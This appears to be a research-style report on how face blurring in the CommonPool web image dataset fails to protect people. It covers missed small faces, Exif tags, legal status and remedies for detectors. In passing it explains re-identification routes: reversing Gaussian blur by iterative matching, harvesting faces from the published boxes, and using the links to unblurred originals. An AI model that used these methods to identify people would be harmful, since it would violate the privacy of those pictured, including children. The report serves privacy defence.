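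Cameras can also write the time, the place and the owner's name into an image file as Exif tags, which blurring faces does not affect. Many people who upload pictures don't know the tags are there. Hong and colleagues downloaded a sample of 12.8 million rows, in which about 102,000 images had location tags. The download program garbled these tags, so they extracted them again for 5,000 of the images. Of those 5,000, 28.6% had a precise latitude and longitude in their tags, and about 6% of the images with precise coordinates also had a full name. Scaling up the 28.6% figure gives about 29 million images with precise coordinates in the full pool.

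### How much a tiny face gives away

Most of the faces SCRFD missed were smaller than about 20 by 20 pixels, and this small size protects many of the people shown. *Low-Resolution Face Recognition* (2018) introduced TinyFace, a benchmark for recognizing faces of about this size. Its faces come from social media photographs and are 6 to 32 pixels high, with an average of 20, compared with an average of 119 in LFW, an older standard test. In the TinyFace test, a program receives one small face and must find another picture of the same person in a collection that also includes 153,428 faces of unknown people.

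The best programs put the right person first in about three quarters of these searches. *50 Years of Automated Face Recognition* (2025) gives 75% to 76% for the leading methods, and *FaceMoE* (Narayan and Patel, 2026) reports 76.2%. A face 20 pixels high on the web is therefore often enough to identify someone if the searcher has a suitable collection of named pictures.

Recognition is far less accurate on surveillance images. *Low-Quality Face Recognition using Center Aligned Representations and Local Margin Constraints* (Dilaver and Riggan, 2026) compared several recognisers on TinyFace and on SurvFace, a set of faces from surveillance cameras. The stronger ones put the right person first in about 76% of searches on TinyFace but only about 20% on SurvFace. Faces in SurvFace are slightly larger on average, at 24 by 20 pixels against 20 by 16 in TinyFace, according to *Recognizability Embedding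 Enhancement for Very Low-Resolution Face Recognition and Quality Estimation* (2023). Blur, noise and poor light evidently matter as much as the number of pixels, so there is no fixed size below which a face is safe.

Missed faces in CommonPool probably fall somewhere between these two results. They come from the web, like those in TinyFace, but TinyFace includes only faces that an automatic detector found, so the missed faces in CommonPool are likely to be darker and more blurred than TinyFace's.

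A real search is also harder than the test in one respect, because the person may not be in the collection, so the program has to reject weak matches. One recogniser in Dilaver and Riggan's comparison, when set to give a false match for one in ten people who were not in the SurvFace collection, found only 6.7% of the people who were. But a caption can make the search much easier. If it narrows the candidates to a squad of fifteen children, the program has to choose among fifteen faces instead of more than 150,000.

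People do worse than programs with faces this small. *Peepers & Pixels* (King, 2025) tested how well people match faces at different resolutions. When the pupils were 10 pixels apart, which corresponds to a face a little over 20 pixels wide, accuracy was 50.7%, about the same as guessing. At 5 pixels it was 35.9%. Average confidence was still 77% and 71%, so people may name the wrong person and be fairly sure about it. Programs also pick the wrong person. *Impact of Blur and Resolution on Demographic Disparities in 1-to-Many Facial Identification* (2023) found that a stranger is more often the top match when the search photograph is blurred or low in resolution. A missed face can therefore also harm someone who isn't in the dataset.

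Sharpening a small face with AI does not reliably restore the missing detail. In *Improving Low-Resolution Face Recognition under Limited Data* (2026), Luevano, Öztürk and colleagues placed a trained sharpening program in front of a strong recogniser and tested it on TinyFace. The right person was among the first five matches in 70.5% of searches with sharpening and 75.0% without it. Reconstructing the hidden part of a covered face is also unreliable for identification (*AI-Powered Facial Mask Removal Is Not Suitable For Identification*, 2026).

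All these figures are for the face in the downloaded copy, which can be much smaller than the one on the web. The child whose face is 20 pixels wide in the football picture has a face 120 pixels wide on the newspaper's site. When faces are about that size, recognisers are more than 99% accurate at judging whether two photographs in LFW show the same person. CommonPool's table lists the link and original size of every image, so a searcher can pick out the large originals. Most images in the pool were small to begin with, so their originals show no more detail. But SCRFD probably misses most faces in large group photographs, where the original has the most extra detail.

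### Clothes, places and other clues

A person can be identifiable in a photograph that doesn't show their face. *Privacy Blur* (Mahloujifar, Kokhlikyan et al., 2025) gives the example of a footballer whose face has been replaced by a black box, but whose team shirt and number still reveal who it is. Any of the eleven children in the newspaper's picture could also be identifiable from details other than their face, whether or not it was blurred.

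Vision-language models, which answer questions about images, have made such clues easier to use. In *VeilLens*, Jin and Li (2026) asked Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview where photographs had been taken, and it located 40.2% of them to within half a kilometre. That share fell to 14.6% after their program edited out revealing details. Ordinary web images may contain fewer clues than these test photographs, so the rate for CommonPool could be lower.

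*MultiPriv* (2025) tested how well more than 50 vision-language models link personal details across pictures and text, an ability that could let someone build a profile of one person. The risk came mainly from the models' ability to reason about the details, more than from their ability to recognize them. The same photographs may therefore reveal more as models improve, even if the dataset stays the same.

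A missed face matters even when clothes or captions can identify the person. A shirt number identifies a child only in pictures of that team and season, but a face also connects the team photograph to a holiday picture or a profile on another site. Linking them can reveal information that no single page contains.

### The faces that SCRFD did find

Blurring protects the people whose faces SCRFD marked only if each user leaves it on. If someone turns it off when downloading, every face still on the websites is left unblurred, whether or not SCRFD marked it.

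The boxes can even help someone collect faces, because a user can cut out the marked areas without running a detector. SCRFD marked a face in about a quarter of the images that Hong and colleagues checked, which corresponds to roughly 3 billion images in the pool. Missed faces have no boxes, so someone cutting out the marked areas would not collect them. A person whose face was missed is therefore more exposed to users who keep the default settings, but a little less exposed to someone who collects faces from the boxes.

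Even a blurred face can sometimes be identified by comparing it with blurred pictures of known people. In *Defeating Image Obfuscation with Deep Learning* (2016), a neural network trained on faces blurred by YouTube's tool chose the right person out of 40 more than half the time, compared with 2.5% for random guessing. *Robustness Analysis of Face Obscuration* (2019) found that some attacks still worked against strong Gaussian blur.

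Another method is to undo the blur. For example, if a blur gives each pixel half its own value plus a quarter of each neighbour's, three pixels with the values 0, 100 and 0 on a black background become 25, 50 and 25. Someone who knows the weights can write three equations with three unknowns, and the only solution is 0, 100 and 0. Pixelation would replace all three values with their average, 33. Many other rows, such as 50, 0 and 50, have the same average, so nobody can work out the original from it.

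Real blurring programs round their results, which makes reversing the blur less exact. Mahloujifar and colleagues showed that an approximate reversal still works. Their method starts with a guess at the original picture, blurs it, compares the result with the published image, and adjusts the guess until the two nearly match. Of the four ways of hiding faces they tested, Gaussian blur was the least private and a black box the most.

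The attacker in their test knows the blurring program, its settings and the blurred area. CommonPool's users have all three, because the code and the boxes are public. Whether the attack works on their copies also depends on how much detail the download program loses when it shrinks and saves the picture. *How important are faces for person re-identification?* (2020) argues that strong Gaussian blur permanently removes the fine detail, and that sharpening programs only generate a plausible face. It also notes that Google's blurring in Street View had led to no major incident of this kind.

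Few people would need to reverse CommonPool's blur, because the link in the same row usually leads to the unblurred original. Reversing the blur matters mainly for images that are no longer online.

### Image models that reproduce their training pictures

A model trained on a photograph may later produce a near copy of it. Hong and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers recovered more than a thousand training images from image generators. They typed captions from the training data into models such as Stable Diffusion and Google's Imagen, and some of the results were almost identical to the originals. Other researchers later recovered training images without the captions by training Stable Diffusion further.

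If an image generator trained on a blurred dataset reproduced one of its pictures, a face that the detector had found should come out blurred, and a face it had missed should come out sharp. The natural prompt for reproducing the picture would be a caption that includes the person's name.

The recovered images are few compared with the billions in the datasets, so the risk to any one person is probably low. It is also unclear which image generators were trained on CommonPool, because developers often don't disclose their training data. Stable Diffusion was trained on parts of LAION-5B, an earlier, separate dataset that overlaps substantially with CommonPool. The models in the DataComp competition learn to match pictures with captions and can't produce pictures.

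Even after training on CommonPool with faces blurred, those models predicted people's race and gender much better than chance. CommonPool's builders suggest that the models use information outside the face, or that the blurring missed some faces.

### When a photograph counts as personal data

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects any information about an identified or identifiable person, including information already public. A clear photograph of a face qualifies even without a name, because someone could recognise the person or match the face with another picture. A blurry face 8 pixels wide in a crowd probably doesn't qualify on its own, but it would if the caption named everyone from left to right.

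Data remains personal if anyone could identify the people in it by means reasonably likely to be used. A single photograph might no longer count as personal data if the blur is strong and nothing else identifies the person. According to Hong and colleagues, CommonPool as a whole is still personal data because millions of its images show identifiable people. They add that Britain's data protection regulator has fined companies that anonymised data inadequately.

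Two features of CommonPool make it especially hard to argue that the dataset is anonymous. Nothing in the table shows which images have a missed face, so a user can't easily set aside the images that remain personal data. Every row also links to the unblurred original. Following that link is the normal way to use the dataset, so it almost certainly counts as a reasonably likely means of identification.

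If the GDPR applies, anyone who decides how to use the images needs a legal basis, such as consent or a legitimate interest that outweighs the interests of the people shown. The rules are stricter for data about health, religion, ethnicity or sexual orientation, and for face data used to identify people. The law covers organisations in the EU whatever their size, and those elsewhere if they offer services to people in the EU or monitor their behaviour. European regulators applied it to Clearview AI, an American company, but it is less clear whether collecting photographs once to train a model counts as monitoring. The law also makes allowances for research, with safeguards.

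American state laws protect people less because they exempt "publicly available" information. California's law applies to for-profit businesses above certain thresholds, such as $25 million in annual revenue. It exempts information from government records and widely distributed media, and information a business reasonably believes the person made public. The exemption doesn't cover material the person shared with a restricted audience, or biometric information a business collected without the person's knowledge.

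Oregon's law has a similar exemption but no revenue threshold. It applies, for example, to organisations that process the data of at least 100,000 residents, and it has covered many non-profits since July 2025. It requires consent to process sensitive data, which includes any personal data of a child known to be under 13.

The main dispute is whether web-scraped images fall under these exemptions. Hong and colleagues argue that they generally don't. A program that copies billions of images can't determine whether the person in a picture uploaded it, so its operator has no reasonable basis for believing that the person made it public. They accept, though, that a business could claim the exemption for some images, such as those from news sites.

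The newspaper's football photograph might be one of these. Hong and colleagues say that Oregon requires consent for children's data whatever its source, but they also say that the law's definition of personal data excludes publicly available information. If that exclusion covers the photograph, the consent rule may not apply. They ask legislatures to stop the exemption from covering children's data, biometric data and indiscriminately scraped data, which suggests that the current wording is unclear.

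These laws also give people rights, such as having their data deleted, but people can use these rights only if they know their picture is in the dataset. Hugging Face, which hosts CommonPool's table, works with a tool that lets people search for their data and ask for its removal. A child whose face was missed in a photograph captioned only with a team's name is unlikely to find the photograph this way.

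### Who is harmed when a detector misses someone

A missed face can help or harm the person shown, depending on what the detector is for. Face recognition at a surveillance camera starts with a face detector. If the detector finds no face, the program has nothing to compare with its database, so the person goes unidentified. In a blurred dataset, the same miss leaves the person's face unblurred for everyone who downloads the image.

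A group that a detector misses more often is watched less when the detector runs on a camera, but exposed more when it is used to blur faces in a dataset. If it misses 10% of the people in one group and 15% of those in another, 100 of every 1,000 people in the first group stay unblurred, compared with 150 in the second. In most of the tests described above, detectors missed darker-skinned people, older people and men more often, although the size of the gaps in CommonPool is unknown.

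The two effects don't cancel out, because a camera usually gets many chances to find a face. Someone who walks past in five seconds appears in 50 frames at ten frames per second. Even with an 80% chance of missing them in each frame, the detector would almost certainly find them at least once if the misses were independent. Misses in neighbouring frames are correlated, so some people will still go undetected, but one missed frame is not enough to hide someone. CommonPool's builders ran SCRFD only once on each image, so a single miss left a face unblurred.

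When a detector misses more faces from one group, that group's exposure may not rise in proportion. Darkness, blur and small size make a face harder to recognise as well as harder to detect, so some of the additional unblurred faces would be of little use to a searcher. But poor pictures also lead to false matches. In Geradts's test with synthetic people, false matches were unusually common for some ancestry groups. People in these groups could therefore be more likely to be mistaken for someone else, whether or not a detector misses them more often.

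A camera operator can install a better detector, which will find people whom the old one overlooked. But in copies of CommonPool that users have already blurred with SCRFD's boxes, a better detector would let a searcher pick out the sharp faces that SCRFD missed.

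## Ways to miss fewer faces, and what they achieve

Anyone can compute new face boxes for CommonPool and publish them to replace the old column. The new boxes would protect people only in copies downloaded afterwards, so a remedy is most useful before a dataset's release. The options differ in how many more faces they find and in how much computing time, needless blurring and human work they involve.

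### Larger inputs and tiles

Guo and colleagues timed SCRFD-10GF at 4.9 milliseconds per image of 640 by 480 pixels on an Nvidia RTX 2080 Ti, a graphics card from 2018. At that speed, by this report's calculation, one such card would need about 950 days to process the 16.8 billion images that CommonPool's builders downloaded. At 224 by 224 pixels it would need about 155 days, if the time falls in proportion to the number of pixels. Neither figure includes loading and decoding the images.

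The small input saved little computation compared with the rest of the builders' processing. They also ran two CLIP models on every image-caption pair to score how well the picture fit the caption. Judging by the builders' training figures, the two models together need about 93 billion multiply-add operations per pair. SCRFD-10GF needs 10 billion at 640 by 480 pixels and should need about 1.6 billion at 224 by 224. The larger input would therefore have added less than a tenth to the total.

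Larger or older detectors take much more computing time. The times and AP scores below come from Guo and colleagues, and the card-days are this report's own calculations.

| Detector at 640 by 480 pixels | AP, WIDER FACE hard set | Time per image | Card-days for 16.8 billion images |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCRFD-10GF | 83.1 | 4.9 ms | 950 |
| SCRFD-34GF | 85.3 | 11.7 ms | 2,300 |
| RetinaFace | 64.2 | 21.7 ms | 4,200 |
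| TinaFace | 81.4 | 38.9 ms | 7,600 |

SCRFD-34GF takes 2.4 times as long as SCRFD-10GF and scores 2 points higher in AP. Enlarging TinaFace's input from 640 to 1,024 pixels added 10 points and took 2.9 times the computation. Enlarging it again to 1,650 pixels doubled the computation for a much smaller gain. Merging the results from many sizes and shifted copies of each image took 41 times as much computation as the 1,650-pixel input alone, and added 0.4 points.

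The detector can recover the detail lost in CommonPool's stored copies only by running on the original image, which the download program holds briefly before shrinking it. In a 1,280-pixel input, a child's face in the football team's photograph would be 51 pixels wide instead of 9. Most images in the pool are small and would gain little, so the program could use the large input only for large originals.

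Another way to keep detail is tiling, in which a program cuts a large picture into overlapping pieces and searches each separately. Buettner, Azer and Flohr (2026), in *Training-Free Anonymization of Driving Data with Promptable Segmentation*, tested this with FM-ANONYMIZE, their blurring program for pictures taken on the road. Searching two tiles as well as the whole frame cut missed faces from 19 to 10, out of 349 in their own recordings, and from 147 to 80, out of 3,597 in the public test set PP4AV. False boxes rose by about a tenth in the first set and a quarter in the second.

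Small collections make it practical to use much more computation per image. For *InFlux++* (2026), a set of videos whose zoom changes, researchers ran RetinaFace on each frame at 640, 1,280 and 2,560 pixels, then merged the boxes. The three passes together process 21 times as many pixels as the first alone. The same procedure would take one 2018 graphics card over 300 years on CommonPool's downloads.

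### A lower threshold

Lowering the threshold takes no extra computing time if the builder does it before publishing the boxes. *EgoBlur* (Raina, Somasundaram and colleagues, 2023) describes a face detector that Meta built to blur bystanders in recordings from its Aria research glasses. Buettner and colleagues ran it on their own recordings at its default threshold of 0.9 and at 0.5. They counted a face as protected if the blur covered at least 80% of its box. The lower threshold raised the share of protected faces from 42.7% to 59.9%, or 60 more faces, but it also added 145 false boxes in 300 pictures.

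*Large-scale Privacy Protection in Google Street View* (Frome, Cheung and colleagues, 2009) describes how Google set its detector to find as many faces as possible, even though this produced many false boxes. A second program then used information specific to street scenes to remove some of the false boxes. The system sufficiently blurred more than 89% of the faces in the test pictures. The team behind nuScenes, a driving dataset, also ran its detectors at a low threshold, and kept only boxes that overlapped an object whose position it already knew.

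Web images lack such information, so a lower threshold on CommonPool would leave more false boxes in place. A dataset builder could publish every low-scoring box with its score so that users could choose their own threshold.

### What extra blurring costs trained models

A larger input, a lower threshold and a second detector all lead to more blurring. Yang and colleagues grouped ImageNet's categories by the average share of the picture that was blurred, and found that accuracy fell more where the share was larger. Top-five accuracy fell by 0.3 percentage points in categories with less than 1% blurred and by 4.0 points in those with at least 8%. A false box on a wall probably reduces accuracy less than these figures suggest, because it seldom hides the object the model has to recognise.

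When CommonPool's builders trained CLIP models on blurred images, ImageNet accuracy fell by at most 1.3 points, and the average score over 38 tests fell by only 0.003 for both selections of training images. These losses include the effect of SCRFD's false boxes. Even if a lower detection threshold doubled the loss, ImageNet accuracy would fall by no more than about 2.6 points.

Blurring doesn't stop a model from learning about people. Yang and colleagues trained an object detector, starting from a network pretrained on blurred ImageNet pictures. Its average precision for finding people was 84.8, compared with 84.4 when they started from a network pretrained on the original pictures, a difference within the variation between training runs.

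Blurring harms image generators more than classifiers. A classifier can ignore a blurred face, but a generator learns to reproduce the blur. *Unlocking Pre-trained Image Backbones for Semantic Image Synthesis* (2023) reports the results of retraining OASIS, a program that generates a picture from a map of labelled regions, on blurred data. The score for how well its pictures matched the maps fell by 5.0 points on COCO-Stuff and 3.9 on ADE-20K, two collections of varied photographs, and by 0.4 on the street scenes of Cityscapes. The paper compares its own training runs with published results, so small differences in training may account for some of the loss. CommonPool's builders also expected blurring to do more harm to generators that have to produce faces.

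Replacing a face with an artificial one avoids part of this loss. Buettner and colleagues took original and altered pictures, ran a program on both that locates joints and facial points, and scored how well the results agreed, with 100 as perfect agreement. On their recordings, blurred heads scored 54.1 and generated heads 79.6. Replacement gave slightly weaker privacy, as a face recognition program matched 6.2% of the replaced faces to the right original, compared with 4.0% of the blurred ones. Replacement also doesn't protect faces that the detector misses.

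### A second detector

If CommonPool's builders had blurred the boxes from both SCRFD and Rekognition, the number of images with a missed face in their check would have fallen from 50 to between 3 and 33, depending on how often the two detectors miss faces in the same images. Recall per image would have risen from 90.5% to between 93.8% and 99.4%. Rekognition would have cost millions of dollars, but a free detector can also help, as YuNet did alongside SCRFD in Geradts's test on synthetic people.

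A second detector helps most if it misses different faces from the first. SCRFD and RetinaFace were trained on the same WIDER FACE photographs, so they may well share weaknesses. EgoBlur is not independent of them either, because Raina and colleagues trained it on boxes drawn by RetinaFace, so any face RetinaFace had missed counted as background.

Searching for bodies is a more independent check. FM-ANONYMIZE combines it with a search for faces:

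1. A program called SAM 3, which outlines whatever a text prompt names, searches the picture for "person" and separately for "face".
2. Another program estimates each person's body in three dimensions, including where the head is and which way it points.
3. The program blurs the head unless it points more than 130 degrees away from the camera, which would show only the back of it.
4. It also blurs any face from the separate search that lies outside the heads it has already found.

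Buettner and colleagues switched off one part at a time and counted the missed faces and false boxes.

| Version of FM-ANONYMIZE | Missed, own recordings (349 faces) | False boxes | Missed, PP4AV (3,597 faces) | False boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 10 | 149 | 80 | 6,439 |
| Without heads found from bodies | 27 | 126 | 294 | 4,343 |
| Without the separate face search | 86 | 118 | 601 | 3,711 |
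| Blurring the backs of heads too | 9 | 352 | 67 | 9,332 |
| Blurring faces under 8 pixels too | 9 | 675 | 43 | 34,638 |

The program missed about three times as many faces without the search for bodies. The separate face search mattered even more, mainly because it found people who were mostly hidden behind something.

In the last row, blurring the tiniest faces protected 37 more people in PP4AV but added about 28,000 false boxes. Buettner and colleagues left these faces sharp by default because people can hardly recognise a stranger from so few pixels, but they warn that acquaintances or recognition programs might still identify someone. In CommonPool, such faces may also be much larger in the original images on the web, which is another reason to blur them.

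FM-ANONYMIZE takes about 3 seconds per frame on an RTX 4090, a much faster card than the one in Guo and colleagues' test. At that speed, one card would take about 1,600 years to process CommonPool's downloads. A simpler version could use a standard person detector and blur the top quarter of any person's box that contains no face box. FM-ANONYMIZE does this when it can't estimate a body.

In SCRFD's input, a child from the football team is about 100 pixels tall, so the blurred strip would be 25 pixels high and would easily cover a face 9 pixels wide. It would also blur people with their backs to the camera. Person detectors also miss some people, so this method would reduce the misses but not eliminate them.

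### People correcting the boxes

In the 20 difficult categories, the workers who corrected ImageNet's face boxes for Yang and colleagues removed 77% of Rekognition's false boxes but found only 56% of the faces it had missed. This is probably because a false box is visible on the screen, while nothing marks a missed face. The workers reduced the misses from six to one on pictures of unicycles, but only from seven to five on pictures of maypoles.

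People could check the images where two detectors disagree, since CommonPool is too large to check in full. In the audit by Hong and colleagues, Rekognition found more faces than SCRFD in about 3% of the images. At five seconds per image, checking 3% of DataComp's smallest subset (12.8 million images) would take about 530 hours, and checking 3% of the full pool would take about 270 working years.

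Skipping the check and blurring every box that either detector drew would take even less work, and false boxes do little harm. Among the images in the audit in which only Rekognition had found a face, automatic blurring would have altered about seven needlessly for every ten in which it protected someone.

### EgoBlur and Segment Anything

Raina and colleagues tested EgoBlur on people of different skin tones, which few makers of blurring programs have done. They drew 259,656 face boxes on frames from Casual Conversations V2, a collection of videos of actors from seven countries. The table shows average recall at an IoU of 0.5 for five tones on the Monk scale. MediaPipe, Google's toolkit for mobile devices, uses the BlazeFace detector.

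| Monk tone | MediaPipe | RetinaFace | EgoBlur |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (lightest) | 98.7% | 99.5% | 99.8% |
| 5 | 99.1% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| 8 | 98.5% | 99.6% | 99.7% |
| 9 | 98.0% | 99.6% | 99.7% |
| 10 (darkest) | 96.6% | 99.7% | 99.7% |

MediaPipe missed people with the darkest skin tone almost four times as often as people with tone 5. EgoBlur and RetinaFace missed almost nobody, so the test can't show how they compare on harder pictures. The FairFace test of SCRFD has the same weakness.

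Faces are much harder to detect in the recordings from the Aria glasses, and Raina and colleagues report no results by skin tone for them. In the colour recordings, EgoBlur found 93.8% of the faces, RetinaFace 90.5% and MediaPipe 53.3%. EgoBlur's recall fell to 85.4% for faces in very dark scenes and 43.0% for faces cut off by the edge of the picture. In the greyscale recordings, its recall in the dark was 75.8%, slightly below RetinaFace's 76.1%. So a detector with 99.7% recall on every skin tone in clear video can still miss a seventh to a quarter of the faces in dark scenes, where skin tone might matter more.

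EgoBlur's results also depend on the kind of picture. Buettner and colleagues compared it with two other free programs on pictures taken on the road. The boxes in the PP4AV dataset enclose the whole head, so the table gives the share of its faces found at a low IoU threshold of 0.3.

| Program, default settings | Faces protected, own recordings | False boxes | Faces found, PP4AV | False boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
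| EgoBlur | 42.7% | 3 | 20.8% | 110 |
| deface | 96.6% | 414 | 84.8% | 5,040 |
| UrbanAnonymizer | 93.7% | 486 | 99.1% | 46,097 |
| FM-ANONYMIZE | 97.1% | 149 | 98.0% | 6,439 |

EgoBlur's default threshold of 0.9 explains part of its low recall, but at 0.5 it still found only 54.2% of the faces in PP4AV. On Buettner and colleagues' own recordings, FM-ANONYMIZE and deface are practically equal, differing by two faces. PP4AV is the fairer test because the researchers had chosen FM-ANONYMIZE's settings on their own recordings.

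Meta trained the first EgoBlur face model on 23 million images with 790 million face boxes, but that did not prepare it for street scenes. According to Meta's *EgoBlur* page, the company trained the model further for recordings from its newer glasses, using 250,000 images, 160,000 of them from those glasses. A builder of a web dataset could do the same with web images, including images of the small and dark faces that SCRFD misses.

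How well faces are protected depends on how a dataset is released as well as on the detector. For *Segment Anything* (2023), researchers at Meta licensed photographs, shrank them until the shorter side measured 1,500 pixels and blurred the faces that RetinaFace found. They published only the altered pictures, so users can't turn off the blurring or follow a link to the original, both of which are possible with CommonPool. A missed face stays unblurred in both datasets, but a face that the detector finds is much better protected in Segment Anything.

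### Leaving out pictures of people

Dataset builders can also drop every image that shows a person, which removes the captions and clothes that could identify someone as well as the face. Asano, Rupprecht and colleagues (2021) did this in *PASS*, starting from 100 million Flickr photographs, of which about 10 million were usable and had a suitable licence. They removed every picture in which RetinaFace found a face or a second detector found a person or body part, which left 6 million. They ran RetinaFace at a threshold of 0.02, far below CommonPool's 0.3, because a false alarm meant losing only one replaceable picture.

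They then limited each photographer to 80 pictures, drew 1.4 million at random and paid people to inspect every one. The inspectors flagged about 2%, the vast majority for car licence plates, so the two detectors had missed few people. When the researchers checked two samples of 1,000 labels themselves, they found two minor cases that the inspectors had overlooked. At that rate the whole set would contain about 1,400 such cases, although with only two in the sample the true number could be as high as 5,200.

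Dropping images works less well if the detector that missed the faces also selects which images to drop. If a user of CommonPool dropped every image with a face box, this would remove about 25,000 of the 100,000 images in the audit's sample, including the football team's photograph and any other group picture in which SCRFD found only some of the faces. The 854 confirmed misses would all stay because they have no boxes.

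The people left exposed also come disproportionately from the groups that the detector misses more often. If it misses 15% of one group and 10% of another of equal size, the first group makes up 60% of the people left exposed.

In Asano and colleagues' tests, models trained without pictures of people did almost as well as models trained with them. They trained the same kind of network on ImageNet, on ImageNet without people and on PASS, then used each as the starting point for an object detector. The detectors reached an average precision of 56.8, 55.7 and 55.5 respectively. On finding the joints of human bodies from few labelled examples, the network trained on PASS scored 40.0, against 39.7 for one trained on ImageNet with category labels. It did worse on a test with many rare kinds of object, scoring 16.6 against 18.9.

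Unlike these networks, which learned from images alone, CLIP models also learn from captions. Many captions describe what people are doing, so removing a quarter of CommonPool would probably hurt CLIP models more.

### How to test a remedy

Most of the figures above come from driving scenes, glasses or older test collections, so a dataset builder would have to test each remedy on web images before choosing one. The test could start with the kind of sample proposed above for comparing skin tones, in which people mark every visible face in random images without seeing any detector's boxes. Five steps would adapt it to comparing remedies.

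1. Download the originals at full size, so that labellers can recognise faces that are only a few pixels wide in the shrunken copy.
2. Have two people label each image independently. Then run a second detector at a very low threshold, and let a third person judge the boxes that neither labeller drew. This recovers faces that people overlook, as ImageNet's workers did.
3. Blur the shrunken copies exactly as a user's download program would, and count a face as protected only if the blur covers at least 80% of it. In PP4AV, UrbanAnonymizer found 99.1% of the faces but protected only 82.1% by this measure.
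4. Report recall separately for faces under 8, 8 to 15, 16 to 31 and at least 32 pixels wide in the detector's input, and for each skin-tone group.
5. Run every remedy on the same images and publish a confidence interval with each result.

The approximate 95% interval for a recall r measured on n faces or images is r ± 1.96 × √(r(1 − r)/n). For the CommonPool builders' check of 528 images, this gives 88.0% to 93.0% for SCRFD and 91.7% to 95.8% for Rekognition. The intervals overlap, but the overlap alone doesn't show that the difference could be due to chance, because both detectors processed the same images.

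A paired test uses only the images on which one detector failed and the other succeeded. The standard one, McNemar's test, squares the difference between the two detectors' failure counts and divides it by the number of these images. A result above 3.84 is unlikely to be due to chance. SCRFD failed on 17 more images than Rekognition, and 17² / 3.84 is about 75, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance if exactly one detector failed on fewer than 75 images. That is the case if both detectors failed on at least four of the same images, which seems likely, although the builders did not publish that number. Running every remedy on the same images therefore makes a small sample more informative.

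Comparing groups takes more faces, because the two groups consist of different people. If the detector's recall is p₁ in one group and p₂ in the other, the number of faces needed in each group is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The value 1.96 limits the chance of reporting a gap that doesn't exist to 5%, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real one. For recalls of 90% and 85%, the bracket is 0.09 + 0.1275 = 0.2175. Multiplying by 7.84 and dividing by 0.05², or 0.0025, gives about 680 faces per group. A gap of five points needs more faces when recall is lower:

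| Recall in one group | Recall in the other | Faces needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 90% | 430 |
| 90% | 85% | 680 |
| 80% | 75% | 1,090 |
| 55% | 50% | 1,560 |

If one face in ten belongs to the smaller group, researchers must label about 6,800 faces to get 680 from that group, which means inspecting about 13,600 CommonPool images.

Two corrections to this number roughly cancel out. Faces in the same photograph share its lighting and size, so they add less information than faces from separate photographs. With three faces per photograph and a correlation of 0.2 between their results, the test needs 1 + (3 − 1) × 0.2 = 1.4 times as many faces. But the larger group would have about 6,100 faces instead of 680, so the test would estimate its recall more precisely and need only about 430 faces from the smaller group.

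The builders inspected 3,293 images for their own check, about a quarter of this number. At 30 seconds per image, two labellers would need about 230 hours between them. Separate results for the smallest faces would take several times as long, because each size range contains fewer faces and recall on small faces is probably closer to 50%.
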